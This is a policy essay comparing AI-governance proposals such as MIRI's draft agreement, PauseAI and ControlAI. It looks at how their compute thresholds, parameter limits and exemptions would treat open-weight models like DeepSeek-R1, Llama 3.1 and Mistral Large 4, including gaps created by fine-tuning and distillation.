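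If algorithms and chips both keep improving at their present rates, someone who spends $31,000 on chips, the price of one H100 in 2025, and trains for a month could match a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today in 4.3 years. If restrictions on research cut algorithmic progress to a tenth of its present rate, the wait would be about 15 years, and most of the remaining improvement would come from chips. If chips also stopped improving, it would be 54 years. MIRI and PauseAI want to restrict both research and chip development because lowering the limit alone would eventually require inspecting people's homes.

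These dates are when the limit would become unenforceable, which isn't necessarily when home computers would become dangerous. MIRI thinks a 10²⁴ FLOP model trained with 2025 algorithms is probably safe. If danger begins at a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach today (the cap in *Keep the Future Human*), the first wait grows from 4.3 years to a little over nine. Nobody knows where the danger begins, so it's unclear how long lowering the limit would remain workable.

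A steady decline would at least give governments warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, as Scher and colleagues point out, but a large discovery might give none.

### Making lawful work unlawful

Suppose a university group trains a model with a billion parameters on a trillion tokens each year, to teach students how training works. The run takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so under MIRI's draft the group needs no approval. If the lower limit falls by a factor of three a year, within six months the same run would need American and Chinese inspectors. The group would face new rules because other people had found better methods, even though its own model was no more capable than last year's.

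Supporters can reply that inspectors can't know which methods an unmonitored group uses, and that with the newest methods, the same 6 × 10²¹ FLOP might produce a much stronger model. This possibility justifies some check, but not necessarily a full inspection. A fairer rule would keep the old limit for groups that declare their training code and use only approved methods, and apply the lower limit to everyone else. The exemptions in MIRI's draft could have a similar effect.

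Sudden reductions are harder on people who have already bought chips or started training. Someone who bought sixteen H100s for $500,000 could keep them at home under the draft, but would have to move them to a monitored facility after the first reduction. Article IV also has no rule on whether a training run that inspectors have approved may finish if the limit falls partway through. A published schedule would give people time to plan, and governments could reserve immediate changes for emergencies. Scher and colleagues recognise that overzealous officials could inconvenience the public for little or no benefit, which is one reason they want major revisions to be reviewed carefully.

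### Is compute a good enough measure of danger?

The broader criticism is that FLOP measures the computation used to train a model, while the danger depends on what the model can do. A model trained to find software vulnerabilities might be dangerous even if it is much smaller than a harmless weather model. Lowering the threshold would cover more dangerous models that were trained efficiently, but it would also cover more harmless ones.

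Miotti and MIRI accept much of this. Miotti describes the thresholds in his treaty as "imperfect proxies", and the treaty lets countries add other criteria, such as benchmark scores or particular dangerous abilities. MIRI also treats compute as a stand-in for capabilities that nobody can yet predict.

Scher and colleagues also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes about what a treaty means. They cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison supports using a number, but the energy released by a 150-kiloton explosion is fixed, while the model that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can produce changes every year. A treaty based on FLOP therefore needs regular evidence about what training runs at its limit can produce.

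The technical body in MIRI's plan would collect that evidence by testing models from declared training runs. But those runs use only approved methods, so the tests would show little about what an unapproved method could achieve. The body could learn more by training small models with newly reported methods and measuring the gain.

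## How each plan treats new, existing and small open-weight models

A lower threshold does not address weights that people can already download. The plans need separate rules for those weights and for small models that stay below the threshold, but many of the plans have few such rules.

The table compares eight plans. E means the plan's text or commentary explicitly states the rule, I means the rule is inferred from the plan's other rules, and S means the plan is silent. For the American bill and Plan A, E entries are based on published summaries and press accounts.

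| Plan | May developers publish a new frontier model? | May people keep, run and share public weights? | May they modify them? | What size escapes control? | Are narrow uses exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's 2023 treaty | No, above 10²⁴ FLOP (E) | No, above 10²⁴ FLOP (E) | No, above 10²⁴ FLOP (I) | Up to 10²¹ FLOP, unless human-level (E) | S |
| ControlAI's 2025 brief | Training licence above 10²⁵ FLOP (E), which publication would probably breach (I) | S | Licence for changes to a licensed model, automatic if minor (E) | Up to 10²⁵ FLOP, unless it has a banned ability (E) | S |
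| ControlAI's 2026 British bill | Yes, unless a minister intervenes (I) | Yes (I) | Yes, unless this builds a precursor skill (I) | No size limit, as abilities decide (E) | No, a narrow hacking model could be covered (I) |
| MIRI's draft | Training ban above 10²⁴ FLOP (E), but no rule on publishing (S) | Run, yes (E); keep and share, yes (I) | Up to 10²³ FLOP, with approval above 10²² (E) | Up to 10²² FLOP (E) | Case by case (E) |
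| PauseAI | Only if guaranteed safe and free of dangerous abilities (I) | S | Perhaps with approval (I) | Up to about 10⁹ parameters (E) | From the pause, yes (E); from approvals, unclear (S) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | With a licence, judged as if safeguards were gone (E) | Yes, under the speed cap (I) | Yes, within 10²⁷ FLOP in total (I) | No report up to 10²⁵ FLOP, but licences depend on ability (E) | Lighter liability and rules (E) |
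| Plan A | Not big companies after 2030 (E) | Yes, outside controlled data centres (I) | Yes, outside controlled data centres (I) | Perhaps small developers' models (I) | S |
| American bill | Above 10²⁵ operations, only with approval after the pause (I) | Yes, unless the model has a listed ability (I) | S | Below 10²⁵ operations, unless it has a listed ability (E) | S |

Most of these plans specify the size or ability at which their controls apply to a model, but far fewer explicitly address weights that are already public.

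If a law doesn't mention an act, the effect depends on the kind of law. Under a criminal statute, people are free to do it. But an agency that approves deployments, like the one PauseAI wants, could decide whether to allow it, so a company that relied on an open model wouldn't know in advance whether it could keep using it.

### Test cases

This section applies the plans' rules to five models. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴, according to Scher and colleagues. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on LessWrong. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active. The fifth is a hypothetical small model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

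Suppose a developer wanted to train each of these from scratch after a plan had taken effect:

| | Miotti's treaty | MIRI | PauseAI | ControlAI's brief | American bill | *Keep the Future Human* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b | Ban | Ban | Pause | No training licence | Outside the pause | No report |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Ban | Ban | Pause | Training licence | Pause, then approval | Report |
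| Mistral Large 4 | Ban above 3.4 trillion tokens | Ban above 3.4 trillion tokens | Pause | Licence above 34 trillion tokens | Pause above 34 trillion tokens | Report above 34 trillion tokens |
| Small model | Safeguards | No approval | Agency approval | No training licence | Outside the pause | No report |

This table leaves out bans on particular abilities, which could apply to any of the models. It also leaves out the British bill and Plan A, because neither sets a FLOP limit for open models.

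Each plan treats R1 and gpt-oss-120b alike because no plan has a limit between 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. PauseAI's plan would cover them only because of its test of expected capabilities.

Miotti's treaty would make it illegal for someone who already has R1 on a portable drive to keep it. MIRI's draft would let the owner keep it but bar anyone from training an equivalent. The American bill would probably not affect the owner unless the new department found that R1 had a forbidden ability. AI Frontiers describes earlier proposals in Congress that would have made it a crime to upload or even download some open models.

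GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranked in October 2026 as the best open model for hacking, is harder to classify. If its training took between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, as Kimi K2.5's did, the compute limits would apply to it as they would to R1. If it took more than 10²⁵, they would apply as they would to Llama 3.1. The compute limits alone would not account for its hacking ability, which is what makes it worrying. The American list of forbidden abilities might cover it at any size. Under *Keep the Future Human*, regulators would judge it as though users had already removed its safeguards.

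The developer can't withdraw a model like this under its own terms. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, has an MIT licence, according to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, an opinion piece whose author used the model for a complete exploit workflow. That licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the software. A government that wanted people to stop using such a model would have to ban its use.

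### Parameters and FLOP

Mistral Large 4 shows how far the two common measures of size can diverge. It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after

10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹² tokens,

and 10²⁵ FLOP after ten times as many. With the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.1, training would take about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is well over MIRI's limit and less than half of PauseAI's compute limit, though on a plain reading the model fails PauseAI's parameter test however little training it gets.

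Llama 3.1 405B has fewer than half the parameters that PauseAI's test allows, but training it took almost four times the permitted compute.

A parameter limit is easy to avoid. Mistral could bring the model under the limit by removing slightly more than 50 billion of its inactive parameters, about 5 per cent of the total. The number of active parameters would stay the same, and so would the training compute. The model would probably be almost as capable.

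For open weights, a limit on total parameters may even be counterproductive, because it exempts smaller models, which more people can run. Running a model requires enough memory for all its parameters, active or not. At one byte each, Mistral Large 4 needs 1.05 terabytes, or at least fourteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each. The small model needs 3 gigabytes and runs on a laptop. If two models are equally dangerous, the one with fewer parameters will therefore spread further once published.

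MIRI's plan would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is enough to hold Mistral Large 4, so a group with the model's weights could run it without being inspected.

### A cheap modification

The model in this comparison is a version of Llama 3.1 405B fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, a LessWrong post about open models, points out that this became possible after February 2025, when researchers published s1, a set of 1,000 worked examples that wasn't available when Meta released the model in July 2024.

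If each example is 10,000 tokens long and the model goes through the set five times, the training takes

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

That is about an eightieth of MIRI's monitoring threshold, so the draft would allow it without a report. Under Miotti's treaty, nobody could legally have the original model to modify.

Under ControlAI's brief, teaching a model to reason should count as a significant gain in capability, so approval wouldn't be automatic. But the application licence covers only changes to "a licensed model", and Llama 3.1 has never had a licence because it is older than the licensing system. The regulator would have to decide whether products based on older open models need a licence, are illegal or fall outside the rules.

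*Keep the Future Human*, by contrast, counts all the compute behind a model. The modified version's total would include the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP Meta used, putting it well above the reporting level. Even a hobbyist who fine-tuned the model for an afternoon would have to report to a regulator, unless the rules made an exception.

### Why the plans have exemptions

The main reason to leave existing weights alone is that a ban on them would be infeasible to enforce. By late 2024, people had downloaded Llama models more than 350 million times, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. Many of those downloads were presumably repeats or automated, but police could not find even a small fraction of the copies. Scher and colleagues point to the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. That precedent also shows the drawback of such an exemption,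 since both superpowers moved their testing underground.

Public consent is another reason to leave existing models available. Scher and colleagues describe their draft as a compromise between effectiveness and political viability, and want to preserve access to current applications. Keep the Future Human presents its controls on computing as minimally invasive because only a few large companies would have to do anything. Withdrawing open models would also cost their users money. According to the opinion piece on GLM-5.2, Anthropic charges $10 for every million tokens that its Fable 5 model reads and $50 for every million it writes, while Z.ai charges $1.40 and $4.40 for GLM-5.2. The piece argues that rules on release protect the margins of companies like Anthropic. Small firms that switched to GLM for its price would probably oppose any plan that took it away.

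Some exemptions also assume that the exempted models are harmless. Keep the Future Human puts small language models among the least problematic systems because they are general but neither very capable nor autonomous. It puts narrow, controllable systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, in the same group. MIRI's team says that models trained with about 10²² FLOP have "so far appeared to be innocuous", and that hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that amount by accident.

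These reasons justify different exemptions. The difficulty of finding old copies justifies exempting only models that have already been published, since a regulator can stop a new release before any copies exist. The low risk of small models justifies exempting them only while they remain weak, which becomes less certain as training gets cheaper.

MIRI's team concedes that its definition of AI may be too broad, and that the rules shouldn't apply to spellcheckers or image recognition. Most such programs would be below 10²² FLOP anyway. A specialised product built on a general model is harder to classify. If a hospital fine-tunes R1 to summarise patient records and publishes the weights, the intended use is narrow, but the model can still do nearly everything R1 can. An exemption for narrow AI should therefore depend on what the weights can do, whatever the developer calls the product.

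### Small models copied from large ones

A size limit works poorly if a small model can learn from a large one. Suppose a group has the weights of a model like Mistral Large 4 and uses it to write all 500 billion tokens of training text for the small model. At two operations per active parameter for each token, the writing takes

2 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 4.9 × 10²² FLOP.

This is more than five times the compute needed to train the small model, but MIRI's draft doesn't count it because it is inference. At the speed MIRI assumes, sixteen H100s could write the text in 35 days and train the model in another week. The project would probably take longer, since writing text usually uses chips less efficiently than training. Still, nobody would have to report it, and the group could publish the result.

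The small model would probably know less than its teacher and be worse at long tasks. The leak matters most if a plan is also meant to prevent misuse, since the small model might make a dangerous skill available on ordinary laptops.

Some researchers want more of these copies. *Position* (2025) proposes that any laboratory releasing a frontier model also be required to publish a small "analog", distilled from it and trained with the same data and objectives. Outsiders could look for flaws in the analog, and the developer could use their findings to make the large model safer. The analog would be more representative than the old open models available to independent researchers. But a halt that included this requirement would also need to require testing each analog before release, because its size alone would reveal little about what it had learned.

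### Many small changes

AI Frontiers reported that by August 2025 developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. No agency could closely examine 338,000 models, and most are probably harmless, so in practice a regulator would have to exempt small changes.

The weakness of ControlAI's automatic approval is that it might apply to every step in a long series, as people build on each other's changes. If twenty successive versions each raise a test score by 2 per cent, the last scores almost 50 per cent higher than the original. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the model it originally licensed.

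MIRI's draft would add up the compute from successive rounds of post-training, but that would still miss the reasoning version of Llama 3.1, which took hardly any compute to make. Most of the work had gone into the original model and the 1,000 examples, and the final step only trained the model on those examples. A limit on modifications can therefore slow people who want to add new abilities to an open model, but it does much less to stop them from drawing out abilities already latent in the weights.

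Fixed limits also affect what developers build. AI Frontiers argues that exemptions for models trained with little compute create a "regulatory cliff", because a developer who crosses the limit suddenly faces uncertain liability and has no clear way to comply. Many would stop just below it, so a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP might lead to many open models trained with 9 × 10²⁴. The licence tiers in *Keep the Future Human* would make this change more gradual. Özcan and colleagues would base each release decision on demonstrated safety and context, which avoids the cliff but requires far more judgement from officials.

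### Publishing before the deadline

An exemption for existing models gives developers a reason to publish before the rules take effect. They would have plenty of time to do so, because MIRI's possible path to an agreement has three preparatory stages and Plan A's ban on new open models from big companies starts in 2030. A company that expected to lose the right to publish might release a model early and test it less, and the exemption would then protect the kind of release that the plan should prevent.

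One remedy is to set the cut-off in the past, for example at the date when governments announced negotiations. Governments couldn't recall models published after that date, but they could order download sites to remove them and forbid companies to post-train them. Most developers would then gain little from rushing to publish.

Governments could also freeze releases while they negotiate. Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure* begins with a similar freeze on training. The US government would ask companies to stop new runs above 10²⁷ FLOP before detailed rules existed. That limit is 26 times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the freeze would hardly affect open models. A freeze on releases would need a much lower limit.

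### Do the exemptions fit the case against release?

If nobody can recall published weights, governments should apply their strictest rules before publication and accept that they can do little about copies already released. Plan A comes closest to this approach. Miotti's treaty is also strict before publication, but it is meant to control existing copies as well.

*Keep the Future Human* warns that once a capability has spread, it is "exceedingly difficult to roll back". This supports its rule for judging open models without their safeguards, but not its timing, because developers would face only liability until licences were introduced. A court could make a developer pay for the harm a published model caused, but people would still have the model. The plan would need an early rule on publishing capable models, even if the rest of the licensing system took years.

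ControlAI's brief would ban certain abilities in models of any size, which makes sense because nobody can undo the danger. But developers need no training licence below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the regulator might discover a banned ability only after release. Requiring a short test before publication would make the ban much more useful. PauseAI wants tests before deployment, and its size limit is low enough that the agency would learn of nearly every new open model. The larger problem is that PauseAI doesn't say how it would treat existing models, so the agency could either ignore them or try to control copies it can't find.

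MIRI's exemption for existing weights is reasonable as long as those models are safe to run. If they weren't, governments would have to control inference too, which they couldn't do for an open model that fits on sixteen unmonitored chips. Open models have become much better at hacking since MIRI wrote the draft agreement, so the exemption would be riskier if the agreement took effect now.

The draft also lets companies keep the closed models they trained before the agreement, and no article forbids them to publish the weights afterwards. If Mistral had a large model whose weights were still private when the agreement took effect, it could publish them a year later. Companies that could no longer compete by training better models might do this to win users. Governments could prevent it with a short clause against publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP that was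 still private when the agreement began. Unlike a ban on old open models, this clause would be practical to enforce, because inspectors would know which few companies had the files.
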